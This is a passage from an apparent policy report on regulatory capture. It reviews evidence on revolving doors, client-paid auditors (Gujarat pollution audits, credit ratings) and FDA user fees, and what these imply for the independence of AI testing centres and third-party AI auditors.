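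The study's sample size is unclear, though. It is roughly 500 people in the introduction, 1,338 in the description of the data and more than 1,000 in the conclusion. Fifty agencies over 23 years amount to 1,150 agency-years, and heads stayed for 4.1 years on average, so 1,338 may be the number of yearly records, not people. Dollar penalties were 486% higher under revolving-door heads, a difference so large that a few enormous fines may account for much of it. Enforcement counts also depend on how many violations companies commit. Because the study adds up each agency's actions against everyone, a head could have spared one future employer without changing the totals much.

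Two of the oldest studies, by William Gormley in 1979 and Jeffrey Cohen in 1986, examined commissioners at the FCC, the US telecoms regulator. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite both studies as finding no bias towards industry. Lucca and colleagues, however, report that Cohen found that commissioners who later joined the industry shifted their votes towards it in their final year. Both descriptions could be right if the commissioners were even-handed for most of their terms, much like the departing analysts at Moody's.

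The best-known figure for pharmaceuticals comes from Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, who counted 55 medical reviewers who worked on cancer drug approvals at the US Food and Drug Administration between 2001 and 2010. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, by Logan Emery and Mara Faccio, cites their finding that 15 of the 55 (27%) later worked for or advised drug companies. The figure covers the reviewers' later jobs, not their decisions. To learn whether these moves affected approvals, a researcher would have to compare how those 15 and the other 40 had treated similar applications.

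### Staff who arrive from industry

Officials may also be lenient towards their former employers. Matthew Kubic, Rui Silva and Sara Toynbee studied more than 250 SEC accountants who check companies' financial statements, many of whom had worked at large audit firms. *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that review teams flagged errors 32% of the time when no member had worked for the company's auditor, compared with 16–19% when a member had. Reviewers with that connection also asked fewer questions and pressed less often for corrections.

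Companies audited by the reviewers' old firms may have had cleaner accounts, but that would not easily explain why the effect was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC and then began to weaken. Toynbee suspects that the leniency is unconscious, which would make it more like what Kwak calls cultural capture than a trade of favours. deHaan and colleagues found no such effect among SEC trial lawyers who had come from private law firms, but they compared those lawyers' cases in general, without separating out the ones that involved a former employer.

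### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict between studies disappears if we separate an official's general strictness from her treatment of one company. She can be strict in general to impress potential employers and still go easy on the one she expects to join. Studies that matched decisions to a particular past or future employer mostly found leniency, while those that measured overall strictness mostly did not. The insurance commissioners only partly fit this pattern, because they were lenient in general, though more so towards their most likely employers.

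The employer's business also matters. A patent law firm wants patents granted and gains little from an examiner's refusals. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC benefits when companies fear the SEC, so it has good reason to hire the people who made them fear it. In AI, a developer that wants its model to pass a test quickly is like the patent firm, while a consultancy that prepares developers for tests is more like the defence firm. Some developers may also want a tester who finds real faults, because they would rather learn about them before release.

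The two SEC studies measured different stages of enforcement. deHaan and colleagues looked at how hard lawyers pressed cases the SEC had already filed, while Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked at whether lawyers brought cases at all. A lawyer who hopes for an outside job might bring fewer cases but fight them harder, in which case both results would hold.

Discretion probably matters too. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, supervisors at the patent office mostly approve junior examiners' decisions with little checking, and an insurance commissioner can decide alone whether to examine a company early. By contrast, a judge and opposing lawyers scrutinize a lawsuit. Tenekedjieva suggests instead that state regulators are more lenient than federal ones, but this cannot explain leniency at the patent office, which is federal.

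Unusually gentle treatment of a likely future employer is better evidence of favours than the number of staff who leave. Nobody has estimated a likelihood ratio for either sign, but departures are common at agencies that look strict as well as at those that look lenient, which pushes the ratio for total departures towards 1. Among bank regulators, departures rose with enforcement, so anyone who treated many departures as a warning of leniency would have tended to raise the alarm in strict periods.

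News of an official's move to industry usually comes too late to serve as a warning, but Tabakovic and Wollmann partly avoided this problem by examining how officials treated firms that might hire them. The same approach could work in AI, where there are few enough likely employers to list in advance.

### Measuring where former regulators go

Brezis and Cariolle, in *Financial Sector Regulation and the Revolving Door in US Commercial Banks*, propose an index of how unevenly former regulators are spread across firms. In their model, a firm gains from regulators' knowledge and contacts only if it has more of them than its rivals. If every bank hires the same number of former officials, the advantages cancel out. The index adapts the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of market concentration:

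RDI = 100 × (√Σ(rᵢ/R)² − √(1/N)) / (1 − √(1/N))

Here rᵢ is the number of former regulators at firm i, R is the total across all firms, and N is the number of firms. If 20 former regulators are spread evenly across five firms, the index is 0. If one of the five firms has all 20, the index is 100. If one has 12 and the others have two each, the sum of the squared shares is 0.40 and the index is about 34.

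Brezis and Cariolle applied this index to five large US banks, using records of 236 people who made 299 moves, most of them since 1990. Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and JPMorgan had the most moves. The index was around 10 to 15 for all moves, but about 26 for influential people who had gone from a bank to a public agency and back, or the reverse. These round trips made up only 6% of all moves, so the higher score depends on very few people.

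The index does not depend on the number of moves, so 200 former regulators split in the same proportions as the 20 above would also score 34. It also would not detect leniency that helped a whole industry equally, as corrosive capture can. Brezis and Cariolle did not check whether a higher score goes with more lenient decisions, so the index describes a possible risk but has not been shown to predict leniency.

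Small numbers of leavers would be a serious problem for the index at an AI testing centre. If five people left and each joined one of five developers at random, the index would average about 27 even without favouritism, roughly double the banks' overall score. The result would mean more if a researcher compared it with the average expected by chance and allowed for large developers hiring more people of every kind.

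### Moves between AI developers and government

People have moved both ways between AI developers and the British and American testing centres. Jade Leung of the UK's AI Security Institute previously worked on governance at OpenAI, and the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the American centre in 2024. The centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic that year. The US government subsequently removed a later director who had worked at Anthropic.

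Developers have also hired well-known figures from both main US parties. Anthropic recruited Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who had worked in President Biden's White House. In early 2026 it appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first administration, to its board. Meta made Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in that administration, its president in January 2026. In Britain, the former prime minister Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the testing institute, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. Two months later OpenAI announced it was hiring George Osborne, a former chancellor.

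None of the politicians among these appointees tested models, so the studies of examiners and enforcement lawyers have little bearing on them. Tenekedjieva cites research on lobbying which found that firms hired former congressional staff more for their connections than for their expertise, and the same may be true of these politicians. A firm that hires from both parties can expect to have contacts in government whoever wins the next election.

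Kelly's move is closer to the cases that researchers have studied, because she led an institute that tested the models of her future employer, Anthropic. The institute signed a testing agreement with Anthropic in August 2024, but this is not evidence of a favour, since it announced an agreement with OpenAI at the same time. To detect favouritism, a researcher would need to know whether the institute treated comparable findings about the two companies' models differently, and whether the difference grew as Kelly's departure approached.

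The public record does not allow that comparison. Researchers would need a full list of staff who joined or left each centre, with dates and employers, but only a handful of senior names reach the news. They would also need to know who worked on which model, what they found and what the centre did about it, including any second round of tests it dropped. The date job talks began would be especially useful, because it comes before the move and might come before any leniency. Even with all this data, centres this small make few decisions to compare, whereas Tabakovic and Wollmann needed a million to measure a gap of a few percentage points with confidence.

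Centres could collect most of these records without publishing names. An inspector with access to them could check whether testers were more lenient than their colleagues toward their own past or likely future employers.

### What a ban would cost

Several of the researchers who found leniency are wary of banning moves between regulators and industry. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that a ban may keep talented people from becoming examiners, and add that the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder. deHaan and colleagues expect that an SEC without a revolving door would have to pay more or accept weaker lawyers. Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite a study of public utility commissioners in which restrictions on later jobs led to shorter terms and possibly to less able commissioners. The restrictions affected industrial electricity prices only temporarily and household prices not at all.

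AI testing centres are more exposed to this problem than most overseers. Few people have the skills to test an advanced model, and many of them learned those skills at a developer. A rule against hiring from developers would exclude much of the field. A long ban on returning to developers would mean that young researchers give up several years of much higher pay after leaving a government job that already pays less. Bank regulators had trouble keeping their most educated staff even without such a ban, according to Lucca and colleagues.

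Moderate restrictions seem to do less harm, but they may also achieve less. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used their pay data to simulate extending the cooling-off period from one year to two. In their model, leniency fell by 0.5% and the supply of people willing to work at the agencies fell by 0.13%. The effects were small partly because staff could stay under the pay threshold, so the simulation is weak evidence about a ban that nobody could avoid. In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching found that congressional staff also kept their pay just low enough to escape a cooling-off rule. In the Kalmenovitz model, doubling the expected penalty for leniency, for instance through closer monitoring, halved leniency but reduced the supply of staff by about 4%.

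What a restriction forbids matters as much as how long it lasts. The one-year US rule forbids former officials from contacting their old agency but lets them advise a new employer behind the scenes. A tester who left for a developer could therefore help it prepare for the tests she used to run, as long as someone else spoke to the centre. A separate rule, set out in the SEC's *Post-Employment Reference Guide* (2017), permanently bars former officials from trying to influence the government on a specific matter they personally worked on, but it does not stop them from taking a job in industry.

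Another option is to restrict which models staff can test. A centre could keep new recruits off their former employer's models for several years, in line with the evidence on SEC accountants, and take staff off a developer's models as soon as they discuss a job there. The centre would keep their expertise, and the restrictions would cover the decisions where researchers have found the clearest favouritism. A small team would still find this difficult. If four of a centre's 12 testers had come from the same developer, the other eight would have to test that company's next model, despite knowing least about how the company builds its models.

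## Are auditors softer on the companies that choose and pay them?

In most industries that use private auditors, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. Everyone in the audit firm therefore faces a temptation to be lenient each time a contract comes up for renewal. An official who hopes for a job in industry may face a similar temptation once or twice in a career.

### How a contract can soften a report

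Suppose a developer asks three firms to bid on an audit of its safety practices, reads their earlier reports, and hires the firm with the mildest ones. All three firms have been honest, since auditors can differ about how much evidence justifies a warning. But if every developer chooses this way, strict firms lose business and lenient ones grow, so audits become softer even if no auditor changes its standards.

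Price matters too, because a firm that won the contract with a low bid saves money by running fewer tests, which find fewer faults. The developer can also influence how results are worded. Suppose a model helped with a cyberattack in 3 of 50 trials. The auditor's staff could defend calling this either a serious concern or an isolated result. They send a draft to the developer, whose engineers object to the harsher phrase. Nobody in the conversation argues for keeping it, and the auditor has a reason to give way because its contract ends in four months and the developer chooses who gets the next one.

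A simple calculation shows what the auditor has at stake. If future work for the developer is worth £3 million, and the harsher phrase raises the chance of losing it by 20 percentage points, that phrase costs the auditor £600,000 on average. The milder phrase is risky as well, because the model may later cause harm and people may blame the auditor. If there is a 2% chance of this and it would cost £20 million in lost business, the average cost is £400,000. The milder phrase is cheaper. In general, leniency pays when

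d × V > q × L

where V is the value of the client's future business, d is how much a harsh report raises the chance of losing it, q is the chance that someone exposes a lenient report, and L is what exposure would cost. The auditor need not do this sum consciously, and the developer need not ask for anything.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how industrial plants got their auditors. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire a private firm to measure their emissions in three seasons of the year and report to the regulator. The rules looked strict, since the regulator recertified audit teams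 every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some of the readings.

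The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. At about half of them, chosen by lottery, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and the plant could not dismiss it. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

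To measure false reporting under the old system, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these other plants near the end of the second year, without warning the plants' auditors that this might happen. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too, but only 19% fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

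The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants in the new system. Because the same firms reported differently when their incentives changed, the improvement did not come from more honest firms replacing less honest ones.

J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that plants in the new system also polluted 28% less. The fall came almost entirely from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's focus on the worst violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The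 size of the fall is also uncertain, because it depends partly on very high readings at a few plants in the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate.

### What the package hides

The researchers introduced the reforms together, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of random assignment, central payment, higher fees or repeat checks. This means it gives no estimate of how much being chosen by the client, by itself, leads an auditor to soften its reports. Some of the false readings may have come from fees too low to pay for the work.

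Reported pollution in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. At plants still in the old system, auditors reported more accurately when a college had recently checked one of their other clients.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked them. Repeat checks would be a weak deterrent if auditors still won contracts by being known as lenient. A randomly assigned auditor would still skip readings if the fee did not cover the cost of taking them. In the calculation above, random assignment removes the link between a harsh report and losing the client, and repeat checks raise the chance of exposure.

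Gujarat later adopted much of the package. In 2012 the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors, and it introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported the trial. Plants now pay a fixed fee, and software picks the auditor. A company can therefore still pay for its own audit, provided it controls neither the choice of auditor nor the price.

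Outsiders could also monitor two warning signs from the trial. One is an audit price below the cost of doing the work. The other is a cluster of results just inside a limit, which anyone can see in the reports without visiting a plant. In AI, this might be a series of dangerous-capability scores just under the level at which a developer has promised extra safeguards. Developers may really stop at that level, so someone independent would have to repeat some of the tests before drawing any conclusion.

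### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

Credit rating agencies once charged investors for their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the four-year gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

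While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to cut the issuer's borrowing cost by roughly 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year per bond in 1974 money. Because Moody's had rated the same bonds, a general improvement in the bond market cannot explain the change. In the published version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues report that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had weaker credit, where the conflict of interest was greatest.

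Higher ratings can still be accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switch and finds that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies that investors paid. It suggests that a contract with the issuer gave the agency better private information. S&P may have raised its ratings because it had learned that some companies were safer than they looked. Private information might have changed its view of weak borrowers most, which could innocently explain even the pattern that Jiang and colleagues found. It is harder to see why better information would lead to higher ratings for the bonds that brought in higher fees.

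Later studies that Duflo and colleagues cite point towards bias. One compared an agency paid by issuers with an agency paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Another examined one agency's ratings of complex debt securities. The team that monitored ratings afterwards was more accurate than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between their ratings predicted later downgrades. An outsider could treat such a gap as a warning sign, since measuring it requires only two judgements of the same product by people with different incentives.

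Having someone other than the audited company pay does not remove bias altogether. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that people acting as raters leaned towards the interests of a paying investor, though less so when the rated company's other investors were sophisticated. An insurer that paid for AI audits might likewise prefer reports that justified a high premium.

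### Do competition and reputation keep auditors honest?

The main argument against regulating these conflicts is that an auditor's reputation is its most valuable asset, because nobody would pay for a rating that investors no longer believed. S&P said in 2007 that "reputation is more important than revenues". On this view, more competition should help, since investors and issuers could turn away from an agency with a bad record.

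However, competition makes it easier for the client to switch to another agency. In the calculation above, this raises d, the extra risk of losing the client after a harsh report. Competition may also lower L, because an agency that expects smaller future profits has less to lose from a ruined reputation.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this using the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Where it grew faster, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became less informative. When Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with only 2.2 times when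 Fitch's share was high.

Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries where defaults were hard to predict anyway. They found that company accounts predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong, and Fitch's growth showed no link to an industry's profits or borrowing. The finding is still contested. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, also adjusted for hidden differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings.

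Evidence on government debt is mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that between 2000 and 2016, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. It also finds that pressure from regulators weakened the temptation to win business with generous ratings.

Overall, these studies give little reason to expect competition to make ratings stricter when issuers choose the agency. Reputation does provide some incentive for accuracy, since Duflo and colleagues report that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge somewhat more. But it did not prevent agencies from inflating ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over those ratings, as *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts.

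Reputation works best as a safeguard when mistakes come to light quickly. A rating agency eventually learns which bonds defaulted, although this can take years. If an AI auditor wrongly judges a catastrophe unlikely and it doesn't happen, the auditor and the public might never learn of the mistake. When the chance of discovery (q) is that low, even a very valuable reputation offers weak protection.

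### Consulting fees and accounting firms

Accounting firms often sold consulting and tax advice to the companies they audited, and critics feared that the firms would approve doubtful accounts to protect this income. Researchers could test whether this happened once US companies first had to disclose these fees in 2001.

In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002), Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found two warning signs in companies that bought relatively more consulting from their auditor. These companies were more likely to report profits that just met or slightly beat analysts' forecasts. They also had larger "discretionary accruals", the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates and that ordinary business conditions do not explain.

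In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam looked instead at auditors' own decisions about whether to warn that a company in financial distress might not survive. Auditors with large consulting fees were no less likely to give this warning. DeFond and his co-authors concluded that auditors' fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputation outweighed the fees.

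The two studies measured different things. A warning that a company may fail is a public statement, and people soon notice if the company collapses without one. Accruals are less conspicuous, and researchers must estimate which part of them is suspicious. In 2003, Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew showed that the result on accruals was sensitive to how researchers made that estimate, and they found no systematic evidence that consulting had compromised auditors. Fees may still influence small judgements that are unlikely to be discovered, without affecting conspicuous ones. For an AI auditor, consulting income is a weaker warning sign than the Gujarat findings might suggest.

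### Limits on dependence on one client

The international ethics code for accountants limits how much an audit firm can depend on one client for fees. The limits are strictest for listed companies, banks and other "public interest entities". If one such client provides more than 15% of the firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must tell the client's board and consider having an outside accountant review the second year's audit before the firm issues its opinion. After five such years, the firm must normally resign. For other clients, the threshold is 30% for five years in a row, after which the firm must consider an outside review but need not resign.

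The code covers audits of financial statements, not tests of AI models, but its limits are easy to apply to an invented AI auditor. Suppose the auditor has three clients and no other income:

| Client | Annual fee | Share of income | Over 15%? | Over 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | £5 million | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Developer B | £3 million | 30% | Yes | No |
| Developer C | £2 million | 20% | Yes | No |

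If the stricter rule applied, the auditor would have to leave all three clients after five years. To keep Developer A's share at 15%, it would need a total income of about £33 million, more than three times what it has. An auditor with three clients and no other income could never satisfy the rule, because the largest client would always provide at least a third of its income. It would need at least seven clients paying equal fees, and there may not be seven leading developers who want an audit.

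The code's 15% and 30% thresholds are judgements, and no study has shown that leniency begins at either. Comparing one auditor's figures over time partly avoids this problem, since a rise from 20% to 50% is worth investigating even if nobody knows what level is safe.

### Who pays AI evaluators now

Private AI evaluators differ in what they accept from developers. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests how well models carry out long tasks, has said that it relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. It has accepted free model access and computing credits from these companies. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it offers all its outside assessors payment, either in money or subsidised use of its models, and that some decline it. It also said that payment never depends on the results.

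Counting only cash would understate how much an evaluator depends on developers. Free computing can be worth a lot to a small organisation, and even an evaluator that takes no money depends on developers for access.

Outsiders can measure dependence only if they know who paid. In late 2024, the public learned that OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, from the research group Epoch AI and had access to most of the problems. Some mathematicians who wrote problems had not known this. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open and said its contract had limited what it could disclose. Readers of the early scores could not take the relationship into account, though none of this shows that the test favoured OpenAI's models.

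### The Illinois audit law

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, companies that develop the most computationally demanding models and have annual revenue above $500 million must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties under the law, which include following its own published safety framework. California and New York have no comparable audit requirement, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

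Under the independence rules, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the findings. The auditor's report must disclose conflicts of interest among its staff and describe how it manages them. But the developer still picks the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire it again, so the auditor still has an incentive to please the developer in the hope of another contract.

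| | Gujarat before the trial | Gujarat during the trial | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | A lottery | The developer |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| Who sets the fee? | The plant and the auditor | The researchers | The developer and the auditor |
| Does anyone repeat the auditor's work? | Rarely | Yes, 20% of readings | The audit rules do not require it |
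| Is there a limit on consecutive years? | Three years | Not applicable | No |

On most of these points, Illinois resembles the system that failed in Gujarat. But American auditors may have more to fear from lawsuits, and large developers can easily afford a fee that covers the work. The Illinois rules do not limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. The law also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count as one.

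Publishing audit reports may help expose lenient ones. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, but may first remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security. It must also send the redacted version to the state. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. Officials may therefore find it hard to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

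CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, said he saw nothing in an early draft to stop his next-door neighbour from working as an auditor. Amendments then required auditors to show competence and experience with specialists in AI safety. A representative of the industry group TechNet objected that private auditors would still be making highly subjective judgements. If she is right, qualified auditors can reach different conclusions, which gives a developer more to gain from shopping around. Members of the US Congress have also released a draft federal bill on independent audits, according to DLA Piper.

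### Licensed private overseers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a larger role for private auditors, with governments licensing several private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that met a body's standards would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that rival bodies could try out different methods. However, developers could prefer the least demanding body, the same risk that Becker and Milbourn describe in credit ratings. Ball recognises the danger of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it.

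A related idea, a regulatory market, would require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators, while the government sets the targets. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) built a mathematical model of such a market in *Both Eyes Open*. In the model, private regulators choose whether to invest in good tests, and companies see this choice before deciding how careful to be. Without the right incentives from government, regulators choose poor tests, because good ones cost more than they earn.

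Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can fail to reward good testing. Suppose good tests cost a regulator 1 unit more than poor ones, and companies behave safely whenever they face good tests. A regulator with good tests then catches nobody and earns no bounty, so it ends up 1 unit worse off than a regulator whose poor tests also catch nobody.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money if the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 3 units, a regulator with good tests keeps 2, while one with poor tests keeps all 3 unless the government discovers what it missed. If the government discovers half of such failures, poor tests bring in 1.5 units on average, so good tests pay better. If it discovers only a quarter, poor tests bring in 2.25 units on average and pay better. The scheme therefore depends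 on a government able to check the regulators' work, much as the reforms in Gujarat depended on the engineering colleges.

Stein and colleagues recommend dividing the work according to what is at stake. Public bodies would take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings, while private firms could audit security and company governance under public supervision. They also distinguish auditors that a public authority appoints from those the company selects. An appointed auditor still wants to be chosen again, but it has to impress the authority with the quality of its work, and it can write a harsh report without necessarily losing the next contract.

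## Do industry fees and advisers' financial ties sway public regulators?

Many public regulators also take money from the companies they oversee, but a company cannot dismiss its regulator and hire a milder one. The regulator depends on the industry as a whole rather than on one client. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, has one of the longest records of such dependence. It has charged companies for its reviews since the early 1990s. It also takes advice from outside experts, some of whom earn money from drug companies.

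### How drug companies fund the FDA

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees to the FDA. In fiscal year 2025, a company paid $4.31 million to submit an application with clinical data (Citeline, *US FDA Corrects Errors, Limits PDUFA Application Fee Increase*), whether or not the FDA approved the drug. Application fees supply only a fifth of the fee revenue, and annual fees on approved medicines supply the rest (Federal Register, 2024). The FDA adjusts both fees each year to reach a total that depends on a formula in the law, so approving one more drug does not increase its budget.

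Industry fees paid for 7% of the FDA's drug-review programme in 1993. By 2024 they paid for 78% of its $1.7 billion cost, according to figures from FDA official Andrew Kish in RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*. ITIF, a think tank that supports the fees, puts the share at roughly 70% in *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). By either figure, the FDA depends heavily on the industry, though not on any single company.

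The industry has most leverage when the law comes up for renewal every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the companies negotiate performance goals and put them in a written agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*. Patient groups and others can comment, and Congress must pass the new law. The best-known goal is for the FDA to decide 90% of standard applications within 10 months; it has six months for drugs that meet an urgent medical need. If Congress let the law lapse, the agency would lose most of the money that pays its reviewers.

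The current user-fee law expires on 30 September 2027, and the next agreement must reach Congress by 15 January 2027. That agreement keeps the existing timelines and adds outside assessments of what determines the result of a drug's first review, according to *What's New in PDUFA VIII* (2026), a summary by BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association. The terms are public before the FDA makes any decisions under them, so they could serve as an early warning sign if such terms affect decisions.

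### Approvals just before the deadline

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. It counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if the drug later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the strongest that a US drug label can carry. In the paper's first version, 14% of the near-deadline drugs had such problems, compared with 3% of the others.

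The FDA pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five black-box warnings, but he said the agency's own records had missed "a whole bunch" as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, which are 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others. Converted into whole drugs, these percentages come to roughly the following:

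| | Serious safety problem later | No such problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved just before the deadline | 13 | 75 | 88 |
| Approved at another time | 11 | 215 | 226 |

Chance alone would seldom produce so wide a gap. In the table, about 54% of the drugs with later problems were approved just before a deadline, compared with 26% of the drugs without them. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 2 for unsafe drugs, though not for captured agencies. A last-minute approval is a modest warning, since 75 of the 88 drugs that had one caused no serious problems.

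The deadline may not be to blame. Reviewers could have cleared the easy applications early and left the doubtful ones until the end, and those drugs would have had more problems under any timetable. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) tried to account for this by matching similar drugs and using data from the years before 1992, when the FDA had no review deadlines. It found that deadlines made approvals pile up just before the due date, and that these approvals led to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. The dispute with the agency continued when *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) challenged the new analysis. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also responded to the 2008 study.

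Drawing on data from the FDA's advisory committees, Carpenter and his co-authors suggest that the damage occurs in the last weeks of a review. By then the agency has mostly settled that a drug works, and the discussion of its label and of how doctors should manage its risks suffers. The incentive they describe resembles the auditor's when deciding whether to issue a harsh report. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and the agency can expect a budget cut soon afterwards, whereas a poor decision may take years to come to light, if it ever does.

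The industry bargained for the deadlines, and safety seems to have suffered, which partly meets Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture. But organised patients also wanted faster decisions, and companies lose money when they have to withdraw a drug. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the deadlines may still have done more good than harm.

### Is the money or the deadline at fault?

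Industry fees were already helping to fund the agency when it reviewed the 314 drugs in the corrected comparison. Fees therefore cannot explain why the drugs approved near the deadline turned out worse than the rest, but the timetable can. If a legislature attached the same timetable to tax money, it might get the same result.

*The Risk We Bear* (2008), by the economist Mary Olson, looked at review speed in general and found that medicines the FDA had reviewed faster drew more reports of serious side effects once they were on sale. The study doesn't separate the effect of money from the effect of deadlines, because both shorten reviews. The difference matters because a deadline can make reviewers skip steps, while money can pay for more reviewers, who can finish sooner without skipping any.

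The case for the fees is that taxpayers had not been paying for enough reviewers. Before 1992, Kish said, "we just didn't have the staff to do the work," and overdue applications piled up. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians, reports that the median approval time fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the 1992 fee law. It also reports that the share of applications approved rose from 60% in the early 1990s to 80% by 2000. More lenient reviews could explain that rise, but so could better applications.

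In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and three other economists estimated that earlier access to medicines was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the loss from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe was 56,000 years. That limit excludes drugs that stayed on the market with new warnings, so it omits some of the harm that Carpenter's team counted. Even so, the benefits look larger than the harms. If industry influence weakened the FDA's reviews in these years, this was weak capture, because the public still gained from the programme.

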